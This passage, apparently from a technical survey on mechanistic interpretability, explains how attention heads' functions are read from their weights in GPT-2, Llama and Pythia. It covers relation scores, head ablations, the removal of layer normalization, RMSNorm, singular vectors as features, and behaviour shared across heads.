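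| Relation | Llama-3.1 8B, fixed | Llama-3.1 8B, normal | GPT-2 xl, fixed | GPT-2 xl, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Name copying | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| Noun to pronoun | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Word to last letter | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| Work to location | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.73 |

With fixed attention, the experiment tests the OV matrix on vectors from the running model. The high correlations in GPT-2 xl show that the tables work well on these vectors, even though effective embeddings contain no context. The correlations are lower with normal attention because some heads attend elsewhere. In Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation for the work-to-location relation (such as "chef" to "kitchen") is low with both fixed and normal attention. No head there scores above 10% for this relation, so there may be little to detect.

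Head 8.11 of GPT-2 small shows how much the attention can matter. Its name-copying score is 0.88 when computed from its weights. Its output scores only 0.23 on "This is a document about" followed by a name, but 0.92 on a prompt that gives two examples of repeating a name before asking for a third. The OV matrix is the same for both prompts, so the difference comes from the attention.

Some heads may rarely use such a capacity. *Improving Transformers with Dynamically Composable Multi-Head Attention* (Xiao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) describes heads whose OV matrix can map a noun to its category, such as "apple" to "fruit", but whose QK matrix doesn't direct attention to the right noun. The paper's modified transformer lets such a head use attention from other heads.

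The tables contain only single tokens, which limits the relations one can test. For example, Llama-3.1's vocabulary has too few consecutive years that are single tokens to test the relation between a year and the next. MAPS also can't express idioms or functions that depend on position. But the results do extend to source words that the tokenizer splits into several tokens. Elhelo and Geva repeated the correlation experiment with such words in three models. In 53 of 64 comparisons, the correlation was higher than for single tokens or at most 0.05 lower. In the rest, it fell by at most 0.13.

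### Removing the heads

Elhelo and Geva next removed the heads with the highest score for a relation and tested the model on prompts that require that relation, such as "The capital of France is". They removed the heads by setting their outputs to zero at the last position only. For comparison, they removed the same number of random heads. They also tested how removing the relation heads affected other tasks.

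| Model and relation | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Relation heads removed | Random heads removed | Other tasks, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B, country to capital | 75 | 97% | 0% | 95% | 89%, 90% |
| Pythia 12B, adjective to comparative | 150 | 91% | 20% | 82% | 92%, 63% |
| Pythia 12B, copying | 150 | 100% | 68% | 100% | 95%, 88% |
| Llama-3.1 70B, country to capital | 118 | 84% | 29% | 85% | 93%, 94% |
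| Llama-3.1 70B, noun to pronoun | 154 | 98% | 98% | 98% | 93%, 92% |

In Llama-3.1 8B, removing just 19 heads lowered accuracy on capitals from 89% to 22%. But removing the pronoun heads had no effect in either Llama model, so other parts of the model must be able to produce the pronoun. Removing the Spanish translation heads also had little effect.

The experiment tests the ranking of heads rather than the 15% threshold. Only 31 heads in Pythia 12B pass the threshold for capitals, but the researchers removed 75 because they included any head that scored above zero. They also drew the random heads from the whole model, although relation heads are mostly in the middle and upper layers. Random heads from the same layers would have been a stricter comparison.

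The results on other tasks partly make up for this, since they show that the model can still do something else. But Elhelo and Geva chose tasks that shared less than 15% of the target relation's heads, so the experiment can't show whether a model uses separate heads for closely related functions, such as naming a country's capital and naming its language.

### Descriptions from a language model

A list of relations only finds functions that someone thought to include. MAPS therefore has a second mode, in which a language model describes what each head does. Taking the largest entries in the table would favour tokens with long embeddings, and they might all come from a few columns. Elhelo and Geva instead looked for the tokens that the head amplifies most, measured by

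‖W_OV e‖ / ‖e‖,

where e is the token's embedding. They took the 30 tokens with the highest ratios and listed the five highest entries in each one's column. They then gave the list to OpenAI's GPT-4o and asked it to describe any pattern or to answer "Unclear".

GPT-4o described a pattern for 62% of the 2,224 heads in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B. Head 16.11 in Pythia 6.9B maps periods of time to longer ones, such as "week" to "month" and "month" to "year". Head 22.13 maps medical terms to the relevant body part or field of medicine, such as "retinal" to "eye". A head in GPT-2 xl maps science fiction terms to related ones, such as "Jedi" to "lightsaber" and "Skywalker".

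Five graduate students checked 272 of the heads. GPT-4o was right about whether there was a pattern in 80% of cases. In 87% of its errors, or about 17% of all heads checked, it described a pattern that the students couldn't see. If the same rate holds for the rest, GPT-4o described a real pattern for about 45% of heads, not 62%. Where there was a pattern, GPT-4o seldom missed it, and the students rated fewer than 2% of its descriptions as poor. But they judged the descriptions against the lists of tokens, so their ratings don't show whether the heads behave this way in a running model.

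### Early layers

In the middle and upper layers, GPT-4o described a pattern for 60% to 96% of heads, depending on the layer. In the early layers, the figure was 20% to 60%, and the students found the descriptions less accurate. The heads that passed the test for one of the 20 relations were also mostly in the middle and upper layers.

The likely reason is that the tables use the unembedding to interpret what a head writes. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, points out that this assumes the model's intermediate vectors use the same directions as its output vocabulary. An early head may instead write information that another head uses, as a previous-token head does for an induction head, and the unembedding may not map that information to meaningful tokens.

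Gould and colleagues give an example of two such forms. Multiplying the first MLP's output for a token by W_U gives words that tend to follow the token, not the token itself. But after training a linear map between the two forms, they recovered the right token for 97.4% of 1,000 tokens not used in training. The MLP's output therefore contains the token's identity, but in directions that W_U doesn't map to that token. A head that copied a token in this form could look meaningless in its OV table.

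The choice of input vector also matters. Elhelo and Geva used effective embeddings for most models but got better results with raw embeddings in Llama-3.1 70B. They always used raw embeddings for heads in the first layer, because those heads come before the first MLP. None of this explains why GPT-4o also found fewer patterns in the last layers, where heads write closest to the output.

### Heads that share keys and values

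Llama-3.1 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads have the same key and value matrices. Each head still has its own query and output matrices, so the OV matrix of head h in group g is

W_OV(h) = W_O(h) W_V(g).

All heads in a group therefore extract the same information from a token they attend to and differ only in what they write. If two heads have output matrices with opposite signs, one raises every logit that the other lowers. Elhelo and Geva found that heads in the same group often implement the same relation or suppress its target.

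This makes it harder to count functions. Four heads that name capitals may all depend on one value matrix, in which case they are not four independent solutions, and any score that leaves out the output matrix gives all four the same result. Qwen-2.5-7B has 28 heads per layer but only four sets of keys and values. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) notes that a score based on value vectors alone would give only four different results per layer.

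### Newer ways to read heads from weights

Singular value decomposition makes it possible to read heads without a table of token pairs. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) applies it to CLIP, a model that matches images with text, in a method called SITH. SITH assigns concepts to the strongest pairs of read and write directions in each head's OV matrix. In many heads, both directions in a pair have similar meanings. For many heads, the concepts match the labels from an earlier method that runs the model on images. A category missing from a set of test images can't cause SITH to mislabel a head. However, SITH assumes that a head's strongest directions show its function, which isn't true of GPT-2's inhibition heads.

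Language models can now also do this analysis. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of three small transformers, each with four layers of six heads, trained on Python code, English text and Japanese written in Roman letters. Kundu removed the embedding and unembedding matrices, so Claude couldn't build token tables. Claude was allowed to do calculations on the weights but not to run any part of the models.

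Claude multiplied out the QK and OV matrices, examined their eigenvalues and computed composition scores. In all 15 runs, it named the induction head that Kundu had identified by running the model. It often named others too, but every head it named had a higher measured induction score than every head it left out. Its results for previous-token heads were less complete. In the Python model, it never found the strongest one, which is in the third layer, because it had concluded that such heads must be in the first layer.

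Claude also had to say what each model had been trained on, and it answered "English" every time. In the study that Kundu set out to replicate, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra named the language correctly in all six attempts and listed exactly the right copying heads in all three models. The two studies used different networks, so the results don't show which language model reads weights better.

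## GPT-2 with its layer normalization removed

GPT-2's matrices leave out one step of layer normalization because it can't be folded into the weights. This step divides each residual vector by its standard deviation. Elhage and colleagues set it aside, partly because they expected batch normalization, which folds into the weights completely, to work as a substitute. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* that language models perform worse with batch normalization. They instead retrained GPT-2 to work without the division, extending a method that Heimersheim (2024) developed on the smallest GPT-2 model in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*.

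### What the division does at each reading

Let s(x) be the spread of a residual vector x, and let all the weights be folded ones. Dropping terms that the softmax cancels, a head's score for a source is

score = x_dest^T W_QK x_src / (s(x_dest) s(x_src)) + b_Q^T W_K x_src / s(x_src)

where b_Q is the folded query bias.

The destination's spread divides the first term by the same number for every source. Without the bias, this only makes the row of attention sharper or flatter. If two sources score 4 and 2, the first gets 88% of the attention. Doubling the destination's spread halves both scores, and the first source's share falls to 73%. With the bias, a larger spread also weakens the first term relative to the second, so attention depends more on the head's fixed preference for certain tokens.

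Each source has its own spread, so dividing by it on the key side can change which source scores highest. If two sources would score 6 and 4 without the division but have spreads of 3 and 1, their actual scores are 2 and 4.

On the value side, the head's output is

Σ_src A(dest, src) W_OV x_src / s(x_src).

Two sources with equal attention can therefore contribute different amounts. Similarly, as more components add to a source's vector and its spread grows, the token embedding makes up less of the head's input, though the token's column in the OV table stays the same.

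The final normalization divides all the logits at a position by one number before a fixed bias is added. This changes how confident the prediction is but, apart from the effect of the bias, does not change the ranking of the tokens.

### Which readings survive

| Reading from the weights | Can the division change it? |
|---|---|
| Sign of one token-to-token entry | No |
| Ranking of the outputs in one OV column | No |
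| Relative size of two components within one vector, at one reading | No |
| Ranking of the sources in one QK row | Yes |
| Copying score | Yes |
| Relative size of paths through different layers | Yes |

Dividing by a spread doesn't change signs, because a spread is always positive. It also doesn't change the ranking within an OV column, because the column describes a single source token and each division multiplies the whole column by one number. Several of the tests that researchers have used on large models, including the successor score and the relation scores of MAPS, are therefore unaffected, since they only compare outputs for the same source.

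Paths through different layers are harder to compare because they pass through different numbers of divisions. Suppose the multiplied-out weights give a token an effect of 12 through two heads in a row and 5 through a single head. If the spread is 3 at each head's input, the first path contributes 12/9, or 1.3, and the second 5/3, or 1.7. The final division shrinks both by the same factor, so the single-head path still has the larger effect, although the weights alone would rank it lower.

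The copying score can change because it combines entries from different columns. The earlier two-token example,

M = [[−1, −3], [2, 4]],

had eigenvalues of 1 and 2 and a copying score of 1. If the first token's vector has one-fifth of the second's spread, the division multiplies the columns by 5 and 1, up to an overall factor that doesn't affect the score:

M' = [[−5, −3], [10, 4]]

The diagonal now sums to −1 and the determinant is 10, so the eigenvalues solve λ² + λ + 10 = 0. They are −0.5 ± 3.12i, each with absolute value 3.16, and the copying score is −1/6.32, or about −0.16. Every entry has kept its sign, and each token's effect on its own logit has changed only by a positive factor, but the score has dropped from the highest possible value to slightly below zero.

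Any symmetric table without negative eigenvalues keeps a score of 1 however one scales its columns. The invented gender head has such a table, with one positive eigenvalue. Scaling the columns of M can change its score because its two eigenvectors are nearly parallel.

In GPT-2, a fivefold difference between ordinary tokens would be unusual. Heimersheim notes that the spread varies little from one text to another, except for the first token and the marker that separates documents. In GPT-2 Medium, the first token's vector is close to ten times as long as the others through much of the network, so readings that involve this token are the most likely to be distorted by such differences.

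### Training the model to do without it

Heimersheim's idea was to replace s(x) with a constant, the average spread over a few texts. What remains of layer normalization then folds into the weights. Doing this everywhere at once destroyed GPT-2 small, and further training couldn't repair it. The loss either stayed far above 20 or stopped being a number at all. The method that worked replaces one spread at a time while the model continues to train on web text:

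1. Train for about 200 steps with all normalization in place.
2. Fix the spread at the MLP inputs, layer by layer.
3. Fix it at the query and key inputs, then separately at the value inputs, which are more sensitive.
4. Fix it before the unembedding.
5. Remove the special treatment of first tokens and document markers, which until now have had a larger constant of their own.

The loss jumped after many of these changes, sometimes to about 20, and then recovered. The procedure used about 500 million tokens and took two hours on one graphics processor. The best model had a loss of 3.000 on held-out web text, compared with 2.966 for a GPT-2 that Heimersheim trained in the same way but with normalization. On the Pile, a more varied collection of text, the losses were 2.900 and 2.850. Heimersheim estimates that a difference of 0.05 is like shrinking the model from 117 million parameters to 93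 million.

Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. The original version was too unstable for the larger models, so they kept recalculating the average spread during training until they froze it. They also penalized differences in spread between positions, so that a constant would fit more of them. The procedure used at most about 1% as much data as GPT-2's original training.

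Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, removed the divisions all together but gradually. Each normalization becomes a mixture,

g × (x − mean(x)) / s(x) ⊙ γ + (1 − g) × c × (x − mean(x)) ⊙ γ' + β,

where c is a constant that makes the two parts match as closely as possible at the start, and γ' is a second gain that starts as a copy of γ. During training, g falls smoothly from 1 to 0, leaving only the fixed part.

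The table gives losses on a version of the Pile without characters that the training text lacked.

| GPT-2 size | Original | Further trained, normalization kept | Removed (Baroni and colleagues) | Removed (Kanavalau and colleagues) | Removed except before the unembedding (Kanavalau and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 | 2.842 | 2.837 |
| Medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 | 2.619 | 2.594 |
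| Large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 | 2.481 | 2.491 |
| XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 | 2.400 | 2.384 |

The second column of losses shows that the extra training alone makes the models slightly worse on this text. For GPT-2 Large, that training accounts for most of the difference in loss between the original and Baroni and colleagues' version without normalization. Training for longer didn't close the remaining gap between their models with and without it.

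Baroni and colleagues' largest model also fails badly on a few inputs. On the unfiltered Pile, its mean loss is 130, although its median is close to the original model's. Three of 10,000 sequences cause the high mean. They contain characters such as tabs in places where the training text never had them, and the model gives these characters such low probability that its loss on single tokens reaches 5 million.

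Kanavalau and colleagues found that the final normalization prevents the model from changing its logits just by making the last residual vector longer. Without it, a longer vector produces larger logits, which reduce the loss whenever the correct token already has the largest logit, so training keeps pushing the vectors to grow. In small models trained from scratch, the logits grew rapidly unless a penalty held the vectors near a fixed length. Baroni and colleagues' penalty compares positions only with their current average, which can drift.

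### What changed inside the model

Direct logit attribution is a common way to measure what a head contributes to a prediction. It divides the head's output by the spread from the intact run and multiplies the result by the unembedding. This is an approximation, because removing the head would also change the spread. Baroni and colleagues compared it with the exact direct effect, which they obtained by subtracting the head's output from the final residual vector and computing the spread again. Across every head of GPT-2 small on 1,000 sequences, the average error was 49% of the average effect in the original model and 58% in the one with extra training. The error was zero in the model without normalization, because its final step is linear.

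The 49% figure is more informative because it measures what researchers neglect when they treat the spread as fixed. But it may overstate the problem, because the comparison used only the correct token's logit. A change in the spread rescales all the logits, so if they share a large common part, much of the resulting shift is the same for every token and the softmax cancels it.

Removing layer normalization did not make attribution patching more accurate. This method uses gradients to estimate the results of many activation patches at once, and researchers had suspected that layer normalization was a major cause of its errors. On 480 prompts from the indirect object task, the estimates were about as far from the real patching results without normalization as with it. The remaining errors probably come from the softmax and the MLPs, which also limit what anyone can read from the weights.

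The first token's vector changed more than the others. In the original GPT-2 Medium, its length jumps from about 500 to 3,600 at layer 3. In the version without normalization, it stays between 300 and 500, much like the vectors at other positions. Many heads still attend to the first token by default, and the share that put at least 30% of their attention there fell only from 55% to 45%. In the original, normalization divides by the vector's spread, which is so large after the jump that a negative score for the first token can end up close to zero. Heads then default to the first token when the other sources score lower. The altered model can't use this mechanism, so either other mechanisms already existed or the extra training created them.

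Some MLP neurons stopped having an effect once layer normalization was removed. Confidence neurons in the last layer have large output weights, but they write mostly in directions that the unembedding maps to almost nothing, so a token table shows hardly any effect. They act by changing the length of the final vector, and therefore the standard deviation that layer normalization divides it by, which scales every logit. When Baroni and colleagues replaced the outputs of the three strongest confidence neurons in GPT-2 Medium with their averages, the loss rose in the original model but didn't change in the model without normalization. The extra training alone made this rise much smaller but didn't eliminate it. A head that worked in the same way would also look inactive in W_U W_OV W_E.

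The models without normalization are also more confident than the originals. The average entropy of GPT-2 Medium's predictions, which is lower when the model puts most of the probability on fewer tokens, fell from 2.86 to 2.53. Baroni and colleagues think the loss of the confidence neurons is only part of the reason.

The evidence about the known heads is indirect. On the indirect object task, attribution patching gave very similar results across layers in the original model, the model with extra training and the model without normalization. This suggests that information about the names travels through the three models in a similar way. But the researchers patched the whole residual stream, which contains the output of every earlier head, so name movers could have swapped roles with their backups without affecting the comparison much.

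### Does a reading of the altered model hold for the original?

In GPT-2 without layer normalization, attention scores and head outputs follow from the folded matrices without any hidden scaling. A researcher could work out what a head does in this model and attribute the same function to the head with the same number in ordinary GPT-2. Heimersheim says nobody knows whether such findings transfer, though other techniques have transferred between related models, which gives some reason to hope. Baroni and colleagues also advise caution because the two models' internals are similar but not identical.

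Removing layer normalization hurts performance only slightly, which could mean that the division never had much effect. Heimersheim takes this as evidence that researchers who treat the spread as a constant probably aren't missing important behaviour. But the original weights fail completely when the spread is held constant, and the model needs hundreds of training steps to recover. During those steps, it may learn new ways to do what the division did. This matters for the attention to the first token, because nobody can tell from the altered model which mechanism the original relied on.

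The altered model isn't needed to determine the signs of single entries or the rankings within OV columns, because layer normalization's division can't change them in the original. The altered model would be more useful for comparing paths or ranking sources. Applying those results to the original would require computing the same tables for the same heads in the original, the model with extra training and the model without normalization, then removing those heads from each. If a head differs only in the model without normalization, removing normalization is probably the cause, but if it already differs in the model with extra training, that training probably is.

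The published claims have become more modest. The 2025 paper concluded that layer normalization "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". The version for a 2026 conference, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, claims only that GPT-2 models can perform comparably without it. A summary on the forum LessWrong, titled *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, mentions that the team also tried to remove layer normalization from the Pythia models but didn't have time to finish.

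The released models can also mislead someone who reads their weights. Layer normalization normally adds a tiny constant under the square root when computing the spread, to avoid dividing by zero. According to Apollo Research's *Model Card for gpt2_noLN*, the model still contains normalization blocks, but with this constant set to 10^12. The computed spread is then always about a million, and a gain of a million cancels it. Software that folds in the gain without accounting for the constant would make each W_OV about a million times too large and each W_QK about a trillion times too large. This scaling would change the matrices' raw entries but not their copying or composition scores.

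### Composition scores before and after folding

The altered models need special training, but folding only changes how the original model's weights are written. Even so, it can change which heads seem to communicate. When Yamagiwa and colleagues folded and centred the weights of GPT-2 small, 16 of the top 60 connections kept their place. The table breaks down those 16 by type, with the projection kernel for comparison.

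| Connection | Top 20 kept, composition score | Top 20 kept, projection kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 1 | 19 |
| Key | 4 | 20 |
| Value | 11 | 18 |

The difference between the types is surprising at first, because folding treats the query, key and value weights alike. One likely reason is that the composition score uses whole QK and OV matrices. With D for the gain and C for the subtraction of the mean, the preprocessed matrices are

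W_QK' = C D W_QK D C

W_OV' = C W_OV D C

so the gain enters a QK matrix twice and an OV matrix only once. After folding, many of the same pairs of heads also appear on both the query and the key lists. Yamagiwa and colleagues suggest that folding makes the query and key weights look more alike to the composition score, and they leave a fuller explanation to later work.

The folded list probably describes the model better. Between an earlier head's output and a later head's keys, the signal passes through D and C, so the virtual weights connecting them are W_K D C W_O. The raw product W_K W_O omits D and C. Yamagiwa and colleagues drew their main wiring diagrams of GPT-2 from the raw weights, which may have made the composition score look worse than it would have with folded weights. Even with folding, the score doesn't account for the spread.

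Folding can change the projection kernel, because an uneven gain tilts the directions that a head reads. In practice the effect was small, and the kernel's values before and after folding had an average correlation of 0.989 across all types of weight pairing. For one type, the composition score's correlation was only 0.546.

### RMSNorm and normalized queries and keys

Most current language models, including the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, use RMSNorm instead of layer normalization:

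RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x / √(mean of the squared entries of x)

RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean or add a bias. If the entries of x average zero, its denominator equals their standard deviation, so a layer-normalized model with centred weights already behaves like one with RMSNorm. Everything above about queries, keys, values and logits therefore applies here. When preparing the weights, one still folds in the gain but must not centre them, because a head in an RMSNorm model can read the mean that layer normalization would have removed.

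Kanavalau and colleagues removed RMSNorm from models with 1 to 30 million parameters while training them on simple children's stories. Removing all but the final normalization raised the loss by 0.7% to 1.5%, and removing all of it raised the loss by 0.8% to 1.8%. These models are far smaller than the ones people use, and the experiments don't cover the extreme activations that appear in large models.

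Some recent models, such as Qwen3 and Gemma 3, also apply RMSNorm inside each head, to the query q = W_Q x_dest and the key k = W_K x_src. Leaving out rotary encoding, the score before the usual scaling is

score = x_dest^T W_Q^T G W_K x_src / (rms(q) rms(k)),

where rms is the root mean square of a vector's entries and G is a diagonal matrix that combines the gains for queries and keys. Doubling x_src doubles both W_K x_src and rms(k), so the score stays the same. The spread of the residual vector therefore no longer affects where the head attends, although it still affects what the values contribute.

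Normalizing the lengths of the queries and keys takes the place of layer normalization. Suppose the query is (1, 0) and two sources have the keys (3, 4) and (2, 0). Their dot products with the query are 3 and 2, so the first source scores higher. After the keys are scaled to length 1, the products are 0.6 and 1, and the second source scores higher. A source therefore can't get more attention just by having a long key. With 64 dimensions per head and gains of 1, no score can exceed 8 after the usual division by 8.

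This also means that the QK matrix no longer fully determines where a head attends. In GPT-2, ignoring biases, any W_Q and W_K with the same product W_Q^T W_K give the same scores. When queries and keys are normalized, pairs with the same product usually give different query and key lengths before normalization, and so different attention, even when the gains are all 1. The squared length of a key is x_src^T W_K^T W_K x_src, so a reader also needs W_K^T W_K, and likewise W_Q^T W_Q for the queries. Normalization doesn't change the sign of an entry in W_E^T W_Q^T G W_K W_E, but the ranking of sources in a row also depends on these extra matrices.

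## Previous-token behaviour and features shared across heads

Removing layer normalization makes a reading of GPT-2's matrices more exact but doesn't separate a head's functions from one another. Models seem to represent many properties of a text, such as "this word is French", as directions in the residual stream, called features. A stream with 768 dimensions probably carries many thousands of features, so their directions can't all be perpendicular. This overlap is called superposition, and it can mislead someone who reads a single head. Many features may have to share the head's 64 dimensions, and the model may spread one behaviour over several heads, so no head's matrices contain all of it.

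### When a singular vector matches a feature

Researchers who split a head by SVD, as in the work on GPT-2's inhibition heads, often treat each singular direction as a feature. The mathematics of SVD gives no reason to expect this. Singular vectors are always perpendicular, unlike features in superposition. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, asked when singular vectors should match features, using a toy model in which both are visible.

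The model has 20 features in 10 dimensions. Each token contains a random selection of features at random strengths, and its vector is the sum of their directions, weighted by strength. During training, the model has to recover the strengths from the vector. It also has one attention head, which must attend from a query token to a key token when the query token contains one chosen feature and the key token contains another. The model learns the feature directions and the head's QK matrix together.

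Without the head, the features formed 10 pairs of opposite directions, one pair per dimension. Franco and colleagues then added the head and trained it to detect feature 0 in the query and feature 1 in the key. After training, its QK matrix had one large singular value, with its left singular vector along feature 0 and its right singular vector along feature 1. These two features had also become perpendicular to the other 18, which shared the remaining 8 dimensions.

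A larger version had 100 features in 50 dimensions and a head that had to respond to 20 pairs. All 40 features in these pairs aligned with singular vectors, and pairs with higher target scores had larger singular values. In a run with four pairs, the most important pair aligned first, and its singular vector reached its final position by about step 1,500. After about step 4,000, a feature from the next pair suddenly moved to become perpendicular to the first pair's, which shows that the features and the head adapt to each other.

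### Whitened features

Let x_1, …, x_N be the features that can occur in query tokens, and let

S = x_1 x_1^T + … + x_N x_N^T.

If all features are equally common and occur independently, S is proportional to the covariance of the token vectors. To detect x_1 alone, a head needs a direction u whose dot product is 1 with x_1 and 0 with every other feature. With more features than dimensions, there is usually no such direction, and the closest one in the least-squares sense is

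u = S^-1 x_1.

Franco and colleagues call this the whitened feature. They prove that a head trained to respond to one pair of features ends up with a rank-one QK matrix whose singular vectors are the whitened versions of those features. The result is limited because the whitening comes from their choice of target. They build the target attention from the whitened features and then show that training recovers them.

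Two unit features 60 degrees apart show the effect. Let x_1 = (1, 0) and x_2 = (0.5, 0.866). Then

S = [[1.25, 0.433], [0.433, 0.75]] and S^-1 x_1 = (1, −0.577).

This vector's dot product is 1 with x_1 and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 with x_2. It lies 30 degrees from x_1, so anyone who took the singular vector for the feature would be off by that angle. The error arises because the best direction for detecting x_1 differs from the direction in which the model writes it. Multiplying the singular vector by S gives back (1, 0), but S depends on all the other features, so this correction requires either the features or a sample of activations.

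The singular vector matches the feature exactly if the features spread equally in all directions, because S is then a multiple of the identity. It also matches if x_1 is perpendicular to every other feature, since S then leaves x_1 unchanged. The toy model reached this second arrangement during training.

GPT-2's features are much less evenly spread. As a stand-in for them, Franco and colleagues used the 24,576 directions that a sparse autoencoder learned for each layer. They measured deviations from an even spread of 10 to 55, where 0 is perfectly even. Their theorem on approximate alignment gives a useful guarantee only below about 0.1.

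In the toy model, features matched singular vectors more closely than the theorem guarantees. When the researchers fixed the features and stretched them along one random direction by amounts like those in GPT-2, the average cosine between a feature and its best-matching singular vector stayed above 0.75 (an angle of 41 degrees). That is only modestly better than chance, since a random direction's best match among ten perpendicular vectors would have an average cosine of about 0.6. Multiplying by S improved the match considerably.

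In these experiments, the head has at least as many dimensions as pairs to detect, but Franco and colleagues also gave a head with 5 dimensions up to 10 pairs. The most important pairs kept their own singular vectors, while the least important ones all shared the vector with the smallest singular value. The head can't distinguish these pairs, so it may respond to a query feature from one pair combined with a key feature from another. Nobody knows how many pairs a typical head in a language model has to handle.

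### The test in GPT-2 and Pythia

In a real model, researchers can't check the match directly because they don't know the true features. Franco and colleagues therefore tested a consequence. SVD splits an attention score into one term per singular value σ_k:

score = Σ_k (x_dest · u_k) σ_k (v_k · x_src).

Only a few terms should be large if singular vectors match features and two tokens contain only a few features that the head responds to. The softmax depends on differences between scores, so the researchers applied the split to the attended token's score minus the average score of the other tokens.

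The heads studied came from the indirect object circuits of Pythia-160M and GPT-2. In Pythia, the terms became concentrated during training, and one to four of them were typically enough to make up the whole difference. Most of the GPT-2 heads also needed only a small number of terms, over 128 prompts. The largest terms in Pythia often came from the smallest singular values. Randomly rotating the singular vectors while keeping the singular values removed the concentration, so a few large singular values can't explain it.

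The count of terms, which is the smallest number of terms that add up to at least the total, makes the result look a little cleaner than it is. If the terms are 5, 4, −4 and −3, the total is 2, so the count is one even though all four terms are large. The comparison with rotated vectors used a different measure, based on absolute values, which doesn't have this problem.

The test supports using singular vectors as candidates for features, but a concentrated score doesn't show what a direction represents. Franco and colleagues acknowledge that some singular vectors may instead follow a direction that many features share. They cite the interventions in Franco and Crovella's *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (2025) as evidence that features found this way affect a model's performance.

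### How heads can share a behaviour

In a one-layer model, a single head that promotes "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" also promotes "keep in bay". Two heads can avoid this error, and they can even handle a third phrase. Suppose that full attention to "keep" has the following effects on the logits:

- head 1: "mind" +4, "bay" −4, "eye" +2
- head 2: "mind" −4, "bay" +4, "eye" +2

The table shows their combined output when their attention to "keep" depends on the current token.

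| Current token | Attention of head 1 | Attention of head 2 | "mind" | "bay" | "eye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| in | 1 | 0 | +4 | −4 | +2 |
| at | 0 | 1 | −4 | +4 | +2 |
| an | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | +2 |

Each token gives the right continuation the largest boost, so two heads implement three rules. Someone reading head 1 alone would conclude that it promotes "mind" after "keep" and, more weakly, "eye". They would have to read both heads together to see that "eye" belongs with "an". The extra +2 for "eye" after "in" and "at" is interference, which does little harm because "mind" and "bay" still get larger boosts.

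These numbers are invented, but trained toy models also split a computation across heads. Jermyn, Olah and Henighan of Anthropic published one in 2023 in which, according to Franco and colleagues, several heads in superposition compute a single output. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* presents a one-layer model whose two heads perfectly solve a task that requires information from several source tokens.

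The heads in that model use the softmax to follow nested if-else rules. For example, a head could attend to token A if the text contains it and otherwise to token B. Since the head attends to B only when A is absent, its output for B can depend on A's absence. The OV table would show this output but not that it requires A to be absent.

### Splitting weights into parts that cross heads

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) develops a method that doesn't assume each head is a unit. The paper uses the term "attention head superposition" only for layers that perform more computations than they have heads, as in the three-phrase example. A behaviour can be spread over several heads even when the layer doesn't meet that condition.

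Their method works on each weight matrix as follows:

1. Write the matrix as a sum of rank-one parts. Unlike the pieces from SVD, they don't have to be perpendicular, and there can be more of them than the matrix has dimensions.
2. Train a second network to estimate how much each part matters to the model's output at each token.
3. Remove the parts that it rates as unimportant, both in random combinations and in combinations chosen to do the most damage.
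4. Adjust the parts so that these removals change the output as little as possible, while as few parts as possible matter at each token.

Testing many combinations prevents the method from overlooking parts that cancel each other. If two parts push the output in opposite directions, removing both may have no effect, but removing only one will change the output.

A layer's W_Q contains the query weights of all its heads, stacked in blocks. One part of W_Q reads a single direction v_q from the residual stream but can write a different vector, u_q(h), into the query of each head h. A part of W_K works in the same way. With rotary encoding, a query part and a key part together add

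(x_dest · v_q) × [u_q(h)^T R(r) u_k(h)] × (v_k · x_src)

to head h's score at offset r. The factor in square brackets depends only on the weights, so one can compare a pair's effect across heads and offsets.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters and six heads per layer. They found about 10,000 parts in use, of which about 205 matter at an average token. The parts describe the model only approximately. Running the model with only the parts rated as having any importance raised its loss from 2.71 to 2.94, about the level it had reached after 12% of its training, and a long enough search for damaging combinations still broke the model.

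### Previous-token behaviour in six heads

In the second layer of this model, head 1 puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token. Most of the other heads also put a substantial share there. If we labelled heads one at a time, we would call head 1 the previous-token head and overlook the others.

The second layer uses only 15 query parts and 48 key parts, which makes 720 pairs. In one notable pair, the query part matters on 96.7% of tokens and the key part on 99.8%, so both are nearly constant, as one would expect of attention that depends on position more than content. The pair contributes most at short offsets and little or negatively at long ones. This pattern is clearest in head 1 but also appears in most of the other heads.

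Bushnaq and colleagues tested this reading by removing the query part. Attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing any other query part did not noticeably change average attention.

The same query part also combines with a key part for punctuation, line breaks and some common words. This pair matters on 16% of tokens and draws attention to earlier boundaries in the text, often further back. Removing the query part therefore disrupts both behaviours. A more specific test removes only the original pair's contribution to the attention scores. In the prompts examined, this also eliminated attention to recent tokens in every head that had given them much attention.

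Both experiments measure attention rather than predictions. The importance ratings suggest that predictions also depend on the two parts, because the second network learned the ratings from the model's output.

### Whether the heads carry the same information

Heads that attend to the same token may still copy different things from it. To compare two heads, Bushnaq and colleagues first compute a matrix for each that describes which directions it reads:

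M = W_OV^T W_OV.

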